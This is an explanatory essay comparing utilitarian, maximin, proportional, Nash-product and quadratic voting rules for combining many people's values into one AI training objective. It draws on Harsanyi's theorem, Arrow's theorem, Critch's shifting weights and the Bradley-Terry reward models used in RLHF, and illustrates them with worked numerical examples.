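# Combining many people's values into one AI objective: utilitarian, maximin, proportional and quadratic rules compared

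## How many people's values become one objective

Preference aggregation is the problem of turning what many people want into one decision. It is the central subject of social choice theory, a field that grew out of eighteenth-century French debates about voting and now spans economics, philosophy and computer science. AI developers face this problem because a chatbot or recommender serves many people at once, while training pushes it towards a single objective, a score that ranks some behaviour above others. People disagree about what the score should reward, so some procedure has to combine their values. Any such procedure is an aggregation rule, even if nobody chose it deliberately.

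Often nobody explicitly chooses a rule for combining people's values. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a model's answers, developers fit a scoring function called a reward model to those choices, and the language model is then trained to score well on it. The usual fitting method treats the people as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when people really disagree, fitting the reward model goes beyond estimation and aggregates their preferences, with the trade-offs between them hidden in the training objective.

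The choice of rule can change the outcome even when the designer knows everyone's ranking exactly. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which three voting rules pick three different winners from the same 23 ballots. Four voters rank the options, here called P, Q and R, in the order PQR, four PRQ, nine QRP, four RPQ and two RQP. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second, so R wins with 25 points against 24 for Q and 20 for P. Instant runoff drops R, which has the fewest first places, and P then beats Q by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options head to head. Those majorities form a cycle (P beats Q, Q beats R, R beats P), so the method discards the narrowest win, P over Q, and Q comes first.

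### A running example

Rankings leave out how strongly people prefer one outcome to another. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is for a person, by that person's own values. Suppose an assistant serves 100 users in three groups, and its operator must choose one of three policies for how it behaves. Users in the same group have the same utilities.

| Policy | Group A (60 people) | Group B (30 people) | Group C (10 people) | Total | Lowest |
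|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 2 | 1 | 430 | 1 |
| Y | 5 | 9 | 0 | 570 | 0 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 4 | 400 | 4 |

Sixty of the hundred users like X best, so a majority vote selects X. A utilitarian rule selects Y, which has the largest total utility. A maximin rule selects Z, which leaves the worst-off group better off than X or Y does.

Every move from one policy to another makes some group worse off, as is normal in decisions that people dispute. The choice therefore can't be avoided by looking for a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off.

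The operator could also choose a policy by lottery, assigning a probability to each one. A person's utility from the lottery is the average of their utilities for the policies, weighted by the probabilities. For instance, an even chance of Y or Z gives a member of group C a utility of 2. Conitzer and colleagues observe that language models already sample their responses from a probability distribution, and that giving the same answer to a controversial question every time may be unfair.

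We judge the rules by three measures. One is total welfare, the sum of everyone's utilities. In the example, majority voting achieves a total welfare of 430 when 570 was possible, a ratio of about 1.33. A rule's distortion is the largest such ratio it can produce in any case it might face. Some familiar rules have no upper limit on their distortion, and *Optimal Voting* (Armstrong and Mattei, 2026) lists the Borda count among them.

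Minority protection is meant for people who could be left badly off when total utility is maximized. One simple form is a welfare floor, a minimum utility that every person or group must get, whatever the total. The height of the floor can change which option is chosen. A floor of 1 rules out Y. Of the remaining two, X has the larger total, and it gives group C exactly 1. A floor of 2 also rules out X, leaving only Z.

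The last yardstick is incentives. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Choosing the policy with the highest minimum fails this test badly in the example, because a single member of group A can report a utility of 0 for Z instead of the true 4 and pull Z's minimum down to 0. X then has the highest minimum, and that member gets 6 instead of 4. Choosing the highest total also fails, but it takes a bigger lie. One member of group C would have to report a utility of 175 for Z to lift its total above Y's. The operator could cap all reports at 10, which would stop that lie but not others. For example, if everyone in group A reports 10 for X and 0 for Y, X wins with a reported total of 670.

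### The four rules

The utilitarian rule chooses the outcome that maximises a weighted sum of utilities,

w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

where uᵢ is person i's utility and wᵢ the weight that person carries. With equal weights it selects Y. The economist John Harsanyi supplied its best-known defence in a theorem of 1955.

Maximin chooses the outcome that maximises min(u₁, …, uₙ), the utility of the worst-off person or group. It selects Z, and would still select Z if group A had a million members.

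Proportional rules give people influence in proportion to how much they stand to gain or lose, or in proportion to their numbers. A person's stake in a choice between two options is the difference in utility between them, dᵢ. Under the stakes version, each person votes +1 or −1, each vote is weighted by dᵢ, and the option with the larger weighted tally wins. Between X and Y, members of groups A and C prefer X with a stake of 1 each, for a total of 70, while members of group B prefer Y with a stake of 7 each, for a total of 210. Y wins by 140, which is also the gap between the utility totals of 570 and 430, because adding up stakes is equivalent to comparing those totals. Influence in proportion to numbers gives a different result. One version is random dictatorship, which draws one person at random, with fixed probabilities, and does what that person wants. With equal chances for all 100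 users, X has a probability of 60 per cent, Y of 30 and Z of 10.

In quadratic voting, people buy votes with money or with voice credits, an artificial currency that everyone receives in equal amounts. Casting v votes on an issue costs v squared, so one vote costs 1, two cost 4 and three cost 9. The option with the most votes wins. The rising price is meant to make people spread their votes across issues according to how strongly they feel about each.

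### One family of welfare functions

The sum and the minimum look like rival philosophies, but they sit at two points of one mathematical family. The power mean of n utilities is

M(p) = ((1/n) · (u₁^p + u₂^p + … + uₙ^p))^(1/p),

where p is a number that the designer chooses. At p = 1 the powers disappear and M is the plain average, which ranks outcomes just as the unweighted sum does.

The formula is undefined at p = 0, where it would require dividing by zero, but it has a limit as p approaches 0. For p close to 0, u^p is approximately 1 + p·log u, so the average of everyone's u^p is approximately 1 + pL, where L is the average of the logarithms of their utilities. Raising 1 + pL to the power 1/p gives a value that approaches e^L as p shrinks. This limit is the geometric mean, (u₁ · u₂ · … · uₙ)^(1/n), which ranks outcomes in the same order as the Nash product, the product of everyone's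 utilities. The name comes from the mathematician John Nash's work on bargaining. In a textbook example from *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018), two people's utilities are either 4 and 4 or 2 and 6. Both pairs have the same sum, but their products are 16 and 12, so the Nash product favours the equal split.

For large negative p, pull the smallest utility out of the brackets:

M(p) = u_min · ((1/n) · Σ(uᵢ/u_min)^p)^(1/p).

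Every ratio uᵢ/u_min is at least 1. When p is very negative, ratios above 1 shrink towards zero once raised to the power p, while the worst-off person's ratio stays at 1. The average in the brackets therefore always lies between 1/n and 1, and it tends to 1 when raised to the power 1/p, which is close to zero. The whole expression therefore tends to u_min, and maximising u_min is the maximin rule.

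The parameter p sets how much extra weight a low utility gets. In the running example, Y stays ahead of Z as p falls from 1 to a little below one quarter, and Z wins at every lower value. At p = 0 the geometric means are 4 for Z, about 3.6 for X and 0 for Y, because a single zero utility makes the whole product zero. X, the majority's favourite, does not win at any value of p from 1 downwards.

*Markets Beyond Nash Welfare for Leontief Utilities* (2018) reports a set of axioms that single out the power means with p at most 1, a family that includes the Nash product. The axioms require, among other things, that a gain for one person with no change for anyone else counts as an improvement, that everyone counts alike, and that a more equal distribution is better, other things equal. Any other function that satisfies the axioms ranks outcomes in the same order as one of these power means. Maximin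 is included only as a limit, because it ignores gains to anyone who is not worst off and so fails the first requirement. The axioms do not determine p, and most of the moral disagreement is about its value.

At least one AI system lets its user choose how to combine competing aims. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for programmes that ration a scarce resource, such as health workers' time. The user types a request, for example to prioritise low-income beneficiaries and older beneficiaries, and a language model writes many candidate reward functions for the allocation software. The two aims compete because the resource is limited. The tool scores each candidate on each aim and combines the scores with a power mean, for which the user chooses the average (p = 1), the geometric mean (p = 0) or the minimum. In the paper's experiments, this method selected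 better-balanced reward functions than the language model did when left to choose, as the model sometimes picked candidates that were worse than another available candidate on both aims. The tool combines the aims within a single request, so it demonstrates the mechanism but does not show how to reconcile the values of different users.

Quadratic voting is a procedure for eliciting and counting preferences, whereas a power mean is a welfare function. A power mean ranks outcomes using a full table of utilities, so a designer without that table can't use it. Quadratic voting produces a decision when people know their own preferences but the designer doesn't, and nobody has to write down a utility. That decision can then be judged by the sum of utilities, the minimum or any other welfare function. Random dictatorship is also a procedure in this sense.

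Ordinary elections have the same split between procedure and standard, since voters submit rankings but the designer wants high welfare. For each value of p, Armstrong and Mattei found the scheme of points per rank that yields the highest expected power mean as the number of voters grows. At p = 1, a kth place should earn the average utility that voters get from their kth choice, and at p = 0 it should earn the average of the logarithm of that utility. For the minimum, the best scheme is a veto rule, under which voters in effect name only the option they like least. These results assume that all voters' utilities are drawn independently from one distribution that favours no option. This assumption excludes blocs like group C, whose ten members all do badly under the same policy, and people worry about majorities because of such blocs.

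### What has to be comparable between people

All the arithmetic so far assumed that a 4 for someone in group A and a 4 for someone in group C are the same amount of the same thing. The idea of utility doesn't guarantee this, because the number records how one person compares outcomes. That person could express the same comparisons on a scale with a different unit or zero, as Celsius and Fahrenheit express the same temperatures.

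If group C's utilities are multiplied by ten, its members get 10, 0 and 40. The totals become 520 for X, 570 for Y and 760 for Z, so the option with the highest total changes from Y to Z. This can happen even if nothing about the ten people has changed. They may have used a different scale or exaggerated, and it is impossible to tell which from the numbers alone.

An obvious fix is to put everyone on a common scale, with 0 for each person's worst policy and 1 for their best. X then wins with 62.5, against 60 for Y and 18.6 for Z. Group A's modest preference for X over Z now counts as much per person as group B's strong preference for Y over X. So any of the three policies can have the highest sum, depending on how the designer sets the units, and setting them requires a judgement about people that does not come from the data.

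The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes between unit and level comparisons, either of which might be meaningful. A unit comparison measures one person's gain or loss against another's. For example, moving from X to Y gives a member of B seven times what it takes from a member of A. A level comparison is about who is better off, as when we say that a member of C is worse off under Y than a member of A. Ranking options by total utility requires unit comparisons but not level comparisons. If we add 10 to the utility of every member of group C under every option, each total rises by 100 and Y still has the highest.

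Maximin depends on how people's utility levels compare. The same addition of 10 gives group C utilities of 11, 10 and 14, so C is no longer worst off under any policy. The lowest utilities become 2 for X, 5 for Y and 4 for Z, and maximin switches from Z to Y. Maximin doesn't depend on units, because any change to the scale that applies to everyone alike and keeps higher numbers higher leaves the same person worst off.

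Unlike either of those rules, the Nash product requires no comparison between people's utilities, provided there is a baseline. Its full form multiplies people's gains over that baseline, (u₁ − d₁) · (u₂ − d₂) · …, where dᵢ is what person i gets if there is no agreement, which *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) calls the disagreement value. Multiplying group C's utilities and baseline by ten multiplies every policy's product by the same factor, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Adding 10 to both leaves the gains themselves unchanged. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) finds the same contrast in a game between self-interested players, where rescaling one player's utility changes the inefficiency of the players' behaviour as measured by the sum of utilities, but not as measured by the Nash product.

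The result depends instead on the baseline, which is what each group gets without an agreement. The calculation that favoured Z set every group's baseline at 0. Suppose group C's baseline were −10 while A's and B's stayed at 0. Group C's gains under X, Y and Z would then be 11, 10 and 14, and Y would win with a geometric mean of about 6.4, against 4.6 for X and 4.5 for Z. Because C's baseline is so low, its gains look similar under every policy, and the product stops protecting it. For an AI system, the baseline could be no system at all, the previous version or a competitor's product, and it is far from obvious which one to use.

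*Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (Shilov, Elokda and colleagues, 2025) brings together older theorems showing that the comparisons one is willing to make between people's utilities nearly determine the rule. The theorems assume that the rule respects unanimous preferences and that its ranking of two outcomes depends only on people's utilities in those two. If only levels of utility are comparable between people, the result is maximin, given a mild further assumption about equity. If only units of utility are comparable, the result is a weighted sum. If neither is comparable, no acceptable rule exists unless the ranking can also depend on a fixed benchmark outcome, in which case the result is a Nash product. If both are comparable, more rules are possible, including a mixture of average utility and the utility of the worst-off.

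Their example of the no-comparison case is irrigation. A regulator cannot tell what a cubic metre of water is worth to farmers with different crops and soils, but it knows their water rights. Using the rights as exponents in the Nash product, with "no water" as the benchmark, gives each farmer a share of the water equal to their share of the rights. Water authorities around the world already use this proportional rule.

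### Two impossibility theorems

Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem explains why comparisons between people matter. With more than two options, no procedure can turn people's rankings into a social ranking while meeting five conditions: it handles every possible combination of rankings; it always produces an ordering without cycles; it ranks x above y when everyone does; its ranking of x and y depends only on how people rank those two; and it has no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences always prevail. Arrow assumed that rankings are the only information available.

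Collecting utilities instead of rankings does not by itself avoid Arrow's impossibility result. Amartya Sen showed that the result still holds if the utilities are not comparable between people, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains. The sum and maximin avoid it by making such comparisons. The Nash product avoids it by using a benchmark, which relaxes the condition that only the two outcomes being compared may matter. RLHF has a further difficulty, because a choice between two answers records which one a person prefers but not by how much.

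Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem in the 1970s. It applies to any rule that picks exactly one winner from people's rankings, when at least three options can win and people may hold any rankings. Under every such rule, either one person is a dictator or somebody can gain in some situations by submitting a false ranking.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with 15 voters and four options under the Borda count. One voter's honest ranking is y, x, z, w, and z wins with 52 points to 51 for x. Because that voter prefers x to z, they can move x to the top of their ballot and z to the bottom, which makes x win by 52 to 51. To do this, the voter needs to know how the other fourteen will vote, and few people in a large population know that much about other voters. Some theorists therefore consider the theorem less of a threat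 in practice than in theory.

A rule can be strategyproof when the theorem's assumptions don't hold. Majority voting is strategyproof when there are only two options, or when the options lie along a line, such as tax rates from low to high, and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Lotteries can also be strategyproof, because the theorem covers only rules that name one certain winner. Under random dictatorship nobody has a reason to lie, because a person's report matters only if that person is drawn, and then the truthful answer is the best one. But random dictatorship does poorly on the other criteria. In the running example, it yields an expected total of 469, while Y would give 570 for certain, and members of group C can expect a utility of 1, no more than under majority rule.

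## The weighted sum: Harsanyi's theorem of 1955

The classical utilitarians gave little reason for adding up everyone's happiness. Jeremy Bentham told readers to sum the good and bad tendencies of an act over everyone it affects. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, finds no attempt by Bentham to justify summing in particular, and no clear statement of it in John Stuart Mill. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, set out the two arguments for a sum that later writers have debated most. One is a theorem about lotteries, and the other is about an impartial observer who might turn out to be anyone.

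### The theorem

A person obeys expected-utility theory if some function U gives each outcome a number and the person always prefers the lottery with the higher probability-weighted average of U. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that such a function exists for anyone whose preferences rank all lotteries, without cycles or sudden jumps, and satisfy the independence axiom. Independence means that mixing the same third lottery into two others, in the same proportion, never changes which of the two the person prefers.

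Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, state Harsanyi's theorem as follows. Suppose that every individual obeys expected-utility theory, and that society obeys it too when ranking the same lotteries. "Society" here means whoever does the ranking, such as a government or an AI developer. Suppose also that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is, a condition called Pareto indifference. Then, whichever utility functions U₁, …, Uₙ represent the individuals and W represents society, there are constants a₁, …, aₙ and b such that, for every lottery p,

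W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + a₂U₂(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b.

Harsanyi's proof contained a mistake, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), but later authors supplied several sound ones. In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin uses a version based on a geometric idea.

The first step is to replace each lottery with a list of the expected utilities it gives each person. In the three-policy example, the lists are (6, 2, 1) for X, (5, 9, 0) for Y and (4, 4, 4) for Z, with one entry per group. An even chance of X or Y has a list halfway between theirs, and other probabilities give the other points on the line segment joining them. The lists of all lotteries therefore form a convex set, meaning one that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Here the set is a triangle with the three policies at its corners.

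If two lotteries have the same list, everyone is indifferent between them, so by Pareto indifference society is too. Society's utility therefore depends only on the list.

Society's utility can be drawn as a height above each point of the triangle. Because society obeys expected-utility theory, the height above the midpoint of any line is halfway between the heights above its ends, and the same holds for every other proportion. The surface is therefore a flat plane, possibly tilted. The equation of a plane is a constant plus a fixed multiple of each coordinate. The coordinates here are people's utilities, so the multiples are the weights. The same argument works for more people, with more dimensions.

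Pareto indifference alone allows weights of any sign. A society that always did what one particular person liked least would satisfy every assumption so far. Strict Pareto rules this out by requiring society to prefer one lottery to another whenever at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers the other. If two lotteries differ in expected utility for only one person, society must therefore prefer the one that person prefers, so that person's weight must be positive. When no such pair exists, for instance because two people have identical preferences, the weights aren't unique, but they can still all be positive.

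No real decision-maker, including a trained model, satisfies these conditions perfectly. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that the less a decision-maker violates the Pareto conditions, the closer its utility function must be to some weighted sum.

### Nothing makes the weights equal

The unit of each person's utility scale is arbitrary, so the size of their weight is too. Doubling someone's utilities and halving their weight leaves society's ranking unchanged.

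Even if the numbers in the three-policy table are comparable as they stand, the theorem allows any of the three policies to be chosen. Y wins if everyone counts equally. X wins if each member of group A counts more than 3⅓ times as much as anyone else, and Z wins if each member of group C counts more than 5¼ times as much as anyone else.

Harsanyi accepted in 1955 that each observer would use their own weights. He later proposed rescaling the utilities to make the weights equal. This is always possible, but Mongin and Pivato point out that no assumption of the theorem justifies it. The original theorem also treats people's preferences as fixed, so the weights could change whenever anyone's preferences did. Mongin (1994) proved a version that covers all possible sets of preferences together, and argued that it answers one of the main objections to Harsanyi's use of the result.

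Giving everyone equal weight requires a further assumption. Karni and Weymark (2024) add one about cases where two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent. They obtain an equal-weight sum of utilities, with each person's scaled from 0 to 1, the scale on which the majority's favourite, X, had the largest sum. *Measure of Morality* (2025) instead requires society to be indifferent when people swap utilities. This makes sense only if the same number already means the same thing for different people.

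*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) cites the theorem to justify considering only weighted sums of users' utilities. Unlike Harsanyi's, these utilities come from a standard RLHF model in which the difference in utility between two answers equals the logarithm of the odds that a person picks one over the other. Someone who picks an answer 99 per cent of the time has a difference of about 4.6, and someone who picks it 60 per cent of the time has one of about 0.4. With equal weights, the first person counts for as much as eleven people like the second, even if the first chooses more consistently only because they read more carefully.

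### The impartial observer

Harsanyi's other argument does yield equal weights. An observer ranks policies without knowing which member of society they will be, and treats every identity as equally likely. Each policy then becomes a lottery with n equally likely results. Each result is life under that policy as a particular person, with that person's preferences. When the observer compares two outcomes for the same person, they must rank them as that person would. If the observer also obeys expected-utility theory, the value of a policy is the average utility,

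(1/n) · (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ).

In the three-policy example the observer therefore picks Y, as the unweighted sum did.

Mongin and Pivato note that the factor 1/n, too, is meaningless until people's utilities share a scale, so it doesn't by itself prove that people are treated equally. The observer has to compare people by judging whether it is better to be one person under X or another under Y. This takes a lot of empathy. They write that Alice can adopt some of Cleopatra's or Shakespeare's preferences, but presumably not all of them. An observer who gives up all their own preferences may also no longer be a particular person.

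The economist Prasanta Pattanaik objected that a bold impartial observer and a cautious one could reach different rankings, because the argument depends on the observer's attitude to risk, which is subjective. The philosopher John Rawls rejected the assumption of equal probabilities and used a similar position of ignorance to argue for maximin, which Harsanyi attacked.

### Whether the utilities measure welfare

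Amartya Sen, and later John Weymark, accepted the mathematics of both arguments but denied that the result was utilitarianism. Suppose someone is indifferent between $400 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or nothing. Expected-utility theory then places $400 halfway between nothing and $1,000 on that person's utility scale. The person may be indifferent because the first $400 would improve their life as much as the next $600, or because they dislike gambling. Preferences over lotteries can't show which explanation is right.

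The cube or the exponential of a positive utility function ranks lotteries in the same order as the function itself. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's version is distinctive because its value for a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the values of its possible outcomes. This property simplifies the mathematics, but it is not evidence that the function measures how well a life goes.

Suppose a person's true welfare is v = e^u, where u is the utility that explains their choices between lotteries. Since u is then the logarithm of v, Harsanyi's sum with equal weights becomes a sum of logarithms of welfare, which ranks outcomes by the Nash product of people's welfare. Every assumption of the theorem still holds, but the ranking now gives extra weight to welfare gains for people who are badly off. It is therefore utilitarian if welfare is measured by u, but not if it is measured by v.

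Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, reply with a proof. They assume that a utilitarian ranking of riskless outcomes exists, based on a sum of individual utilities, and show that anyone who meets Harsanyi's conditions must rank outcomes by a weighted version of that sum. This answers critics who believe in a measurable sum of welfare and doubt only that the theorem has anything to do with it. It won't persuade someone who doubts that the sum exists, because the proof assumes that it does.

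Greaves offers a different defence, arguing that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" didn't refer to one exact quantity. Several numerical scales fitted what people meant, and Harsanyi chose one of them. On this view, he didn't confuse utility with welfare, because there was no separate, precise quantity called welfare. In passages that Nebel quotes, the philosopher John Broome went further and held that quantities of people's good get their meaning from adding up to the general good. Nebel disagrees and thinks there is some independent way to compare people.

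Mongin and Pivato take the middle position that the critics have shown these utilities might not measure welfare, but haven't shown that they don't. Greaves's defence seems right about the history, but it does little to help a designer decide whether a cautious user's reluctance to gamble should affect how much that user's gains count.

### Fair lotteries

The economist Peter Diamond attacked the assumption that society should obey expected-utility theory. His 1967 argument fits a case that Bradley and Stefánsson discuss, in which two patients have an equal claim to one kidney. Suppose getting the kidney is worth 1 and not getting it is worth 0. Giving it to the first patient produces a total of 1. Tossing a coin gives each patient an expected utility of a half, which also adds up to 1. The two procedures therefore have the same total, yet most people would say the coin toss is fairer.

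Under a weighted sum, randomising is never better than choosing the best option outright, because a lottery's value is an average of the values of its possible results. In the model of Wojtowicz and colleagues, the system that maximises a weighted sum always gives whichever answer has the higher weighted utility. It therefore doesn't vary its answers to controversial questions, though Conitzer and colleagues thought varied answers might be fairer. Randomising can, however, raise the Nash product of expected utilities. In the three-policy example, the geometric mean of those utilities is about 4.6 for an even chance of Y or Z, higher than for either policy alone.

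Harsanyi first replied that society should meet ordinary standards of rationality, but Sen answered that those standards were what was in dispute. Harsanyi also argued that a "great lottery of life" had already given everyone an equal chance of being either patient, so a further coin toss added nothing. A patient who loses the kidney because a doctor preferred the other one is unlikely to accept that the lottery had already happened at birth. Mongin and Pivato also cite work by Simon Grant and colleagues, who argue that lotteries over who one is and lotteries over what happens need not obey the same axioms.

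Another defence counts unfair treatment as a harm and includes it in the utilities. The outcome in which a patient loses a fair toss is then better than the one in which the doctor passes them over without a toss, so tossing the coin gives the higher sum. This works, but people's utilities must then reflect how the decision was made as well as who got what, and the theorem doesn't determine how large that harm is.

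Departing from the sum also has drawbacks. Mongin and Pivato give an example with two people and two equally likely states. Under the first prospect, one person gets 9 and the other 81, and chance decides which. Under the second, the amounts are 25 and 64. Each person expects 45 from the first prospect and 44.5 from the second, so both prefer the first. A rule that favours equality by adding up the square roots of the amounts once the result is known scores the first prospect at 3 + 9 = 12 and the second at 5 + 8 = 13 in either state. It therefore chooses the second prospect, even though both people prefer the first.

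Harsanyi's theorem shows that some clash of this kind is unavoidable. If individuals obey expected-utility theory, any rule that isn't a weighted sum of their utilities must either abandon that theory for society, as Diamond recommended, or violate unanimity in some cases. The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies this result to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposal that an AI should pursue what people would want if they knew more. It concludes that designers should give up any separate term for equality, because the axioms are more trustworthy than the intuition that supports such a term. That conclusion is premature, since the intuition in Diamond's coin example is about whether one of those axioms is right.

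### The separateness of persons

Rawls made a broader objection in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). One person may sensibly accept pain now for a larger benefit later, because the same person receives both. Rawls argued that utilitarianism extends this way of choosing to a whole society, and so "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". In the three-policy example, when Y replaces Z, each member of group C loses 4 units and gets nothing in return, while each member of group A gains 1 unit. Group A is six times as large as group C, so its total gain exceeds C's total loss even without counting group B.

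The charge fits the impartial observer argument well, which treats other people's lives as possible results of one person's gamble. The aggregation theorem doesn't merge people in this way, and its Pareto conditions refer to each person separately. But it assumes that society should rank lotteries by a theory of prudent individual choice. Anyone who takes the separateness of persons seriously can reject that assumption, as Diamond did.

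Utilitarians answer that disputed decisions always help some people at the expense of others. If a hospital can relieve either one patient's severe pain or five patients' moderate pain, refusing to add up the five patients' pain favors the one. This is a fair objection to banning all trade-offs, but it leaves open how heavily the losses of the worst-off should count. Giving group C a larger weight helps it only up to a point, because enough other people will outweigh any finite weight.

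Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes rights as claims against collectives and says that these claims resist aggregation. He suspects that developers will find it hard to guarantee such rights in systems trained by reinforcement learning. These systems learn by maximising total reward, so they share the basic structure of utilitarianism. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a developer can at least limit the harm to any person or group and maximise the weighted sum within that limit. This works like a welfare floor if the developer knows the utilities.

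### When people also disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to the same outcomes. But people who disagree about values usually disagree about facts too, such as whether a policy will cause unemployment. The statistician Leonard Savage extended expected-utility theory to let each person have their own probabilities. Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, showed that Harsanyi's result then no longer holds. If two people differ in both their utilities and their probabilities, no society can obey Savage's theory and also respect every unanimous preference, including cases where one person has a preference and the other is indifferent. Under weaker Pareto conditions, the only solution is a dictatorship in which society copies one person's utilities and probabilities.

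Mongin and Pivato explain the result by counting terms. With two possible states of the world, society's expected utility has two terms, each the probability of a state times a utility. A weighted sum of two people's expected utilities has four terms. These reduce to two if the people share their probabilities or their utilities, because the shared values can then be factored out. If they share neither, one person's weight must be zero.

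In a variation on their example, Ann thinks that state 1 has a probability of 60 per cent, and Ben thinks the same of state 2. A project would give Ann 20 in state 1 and −25 in state 2, and the reverse for Ben. Each expects 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 25 = 2, so both prefer the project to doing nothing. Yet the total is −5 in either state, so a society that counts them equally must overrule both and reject the project, whatever it believes about the states. Mongin calls such agreement spurious unanimity because it depends on Ann and Ben holding contradictory beliefs.

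Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed that society should respect unanimity only where people agree on the relevant probabilities. Society then uses a weighted sum of utilities and a weighted average of beliefs. But averaging beliefs can lose information. Mongin and Pivato describe three states with probabilities of 49, 2 and 49 per cent. One person learns that the third state is false and another learns that the first is false. Their combined information shows that the second is true, but each of them gives it a probability of only about 4 per cent, so the average is also about 4 per cent.

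Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, keeps the weighted sum for values but combines beliefs geometrically, by multiplying powers of people's probabilities and rescaling the results to add up to 1. In the three-state case, this gives the second state a probability of 1, because at least one person gives each of the other states a probability of zero. Dietrich proves that, under some mild conditions, only rules of this type let a group both obey expected-utility theory and update correctly on new evidence.

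### Weights that follow the better forecaster

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, keeps the full Pareto principle and gives up fixed weights. Two players with different beliefs agree on a policy for a machine that will act for them both, and each knows what the other believes. A policy is Pareto optimal if no alternative is better for one player without being worse for the other, where each player judges by their own beliefs. Critch proves that at every step such a policy must maximise

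w₁ · P₁ · E₁[U₁] + w₂ · P₂ · E₂[U₂],

where w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights and E₁[U₁] is player 1's expected utility by player 1's own beliefs. P₁ is the probability that player 1 gave in advance to what the machine has since observed, given its actions. A player who predicted the observations well has a high P, and so gains influence over what the machine pursues.

In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. Each starts with a weight of 0.5. If the robot sees red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1.

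| Robot's choice | Score with fixed weights | Score after red | Score after green |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Alice | 15 | 27 | 3 |
| Half each | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| All to Bob | 15 | 3 | 27 |

With fixed equal weights, the robot splits the cake and each player gets 20. With shifting weights, it gives the whole cake to whoever guessed the colour correctly, and each player, being 90% sure of their guess, expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Critch proves that no fixed weights can give both players an expectation this high. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), a later version of the work, compares the policy to a $100 bet on a pop star's birth year, which matters to neither party until they bet on it.

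Alice and Bob can't both be right, however. Whichever colour appears, one of them gets 30 and the other gets nothing, whereas splitting the cake would have produced a total of 40. The policy is Pareto optimal by the players' own beliefs, but it is certain to lose a quarter of the available welfare. This is another case of spurious unanimity, and Critch's rule acts on it.

Milder disagreements also build up. Suppose the robot makes a series of independent observations before dividing the cake. Alice thinks each one has a 60 per cent chance of being red, and Bob thinks the chance is 40 per cent. Every red multiplies the ratio of her weight to his by 1.5, so her weight is 0.6 after one red, 0.69 after two and 0.98 after ten in a row. The robot gives her the whole cake once her weight passes two thirds, so two reds are enough. If the robot divides the cake after two observations, each player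 expects 20.4, slightly more than the 20 from an even split. If red and green are equally likely, each actually gets 17.5 on average.

This is worrying for minorities, because a group with poor access to information can lose nearly all its influence over what the machine values, even though being wrong about the facts doesn't make anyone's interests matter less. Critch answers that the players must accept the shift or forgo deals that both want. That argument has some force for two states or companies that negotiate as equals, but much less for the users of a chatbot, who never bargained over its policy and don't know one another's beliefs.

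Pareto optimality is also a weak requirement, as Critch acknowledges. A policy that serves player 1 and ignores player 2 meets it, with w₂ = 0. The result also gives players no reason to be honest. Critch warns that they may overstate how well they would do without an agreement, or misreport their beliefs to exaggerate how much the machine's decisions affect them. Fixed weights don't prevent lying either. If Alice and Bob had the same beliefs and equal weights, Bob could get the robot to give him a whole cake by claiming it was worth 50 to him.

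## Language models trained on pooled human comparisons

A developer who trains a language model on human feedback doesn't have to choose a weight for anyone's utility, because fitting the reward model determines the trade-offs between people. Whether those trade-offs are utilitarian depends largely on how often people pick the answer they like less.

### What the reward model learns

Developers usually fit reward models with the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since the 1950s. Each answer y has a reward r(y), and the formula assumes that a person picks y over z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Equal rewards give each answer a 50 per cent chance, a gap of 1 gives the better answer 73 per cent, and a gap of 3 gives it 95 per cent. Fitting means finding the rewards that minimise

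L = Σ log(1 + e^(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))),

where the sum runs over all recorded comparisons. Nothing in this loss depends on who made a comparison. If two labellers disagree about a pair, the loss is the same as if one labeller had answered it both ways.

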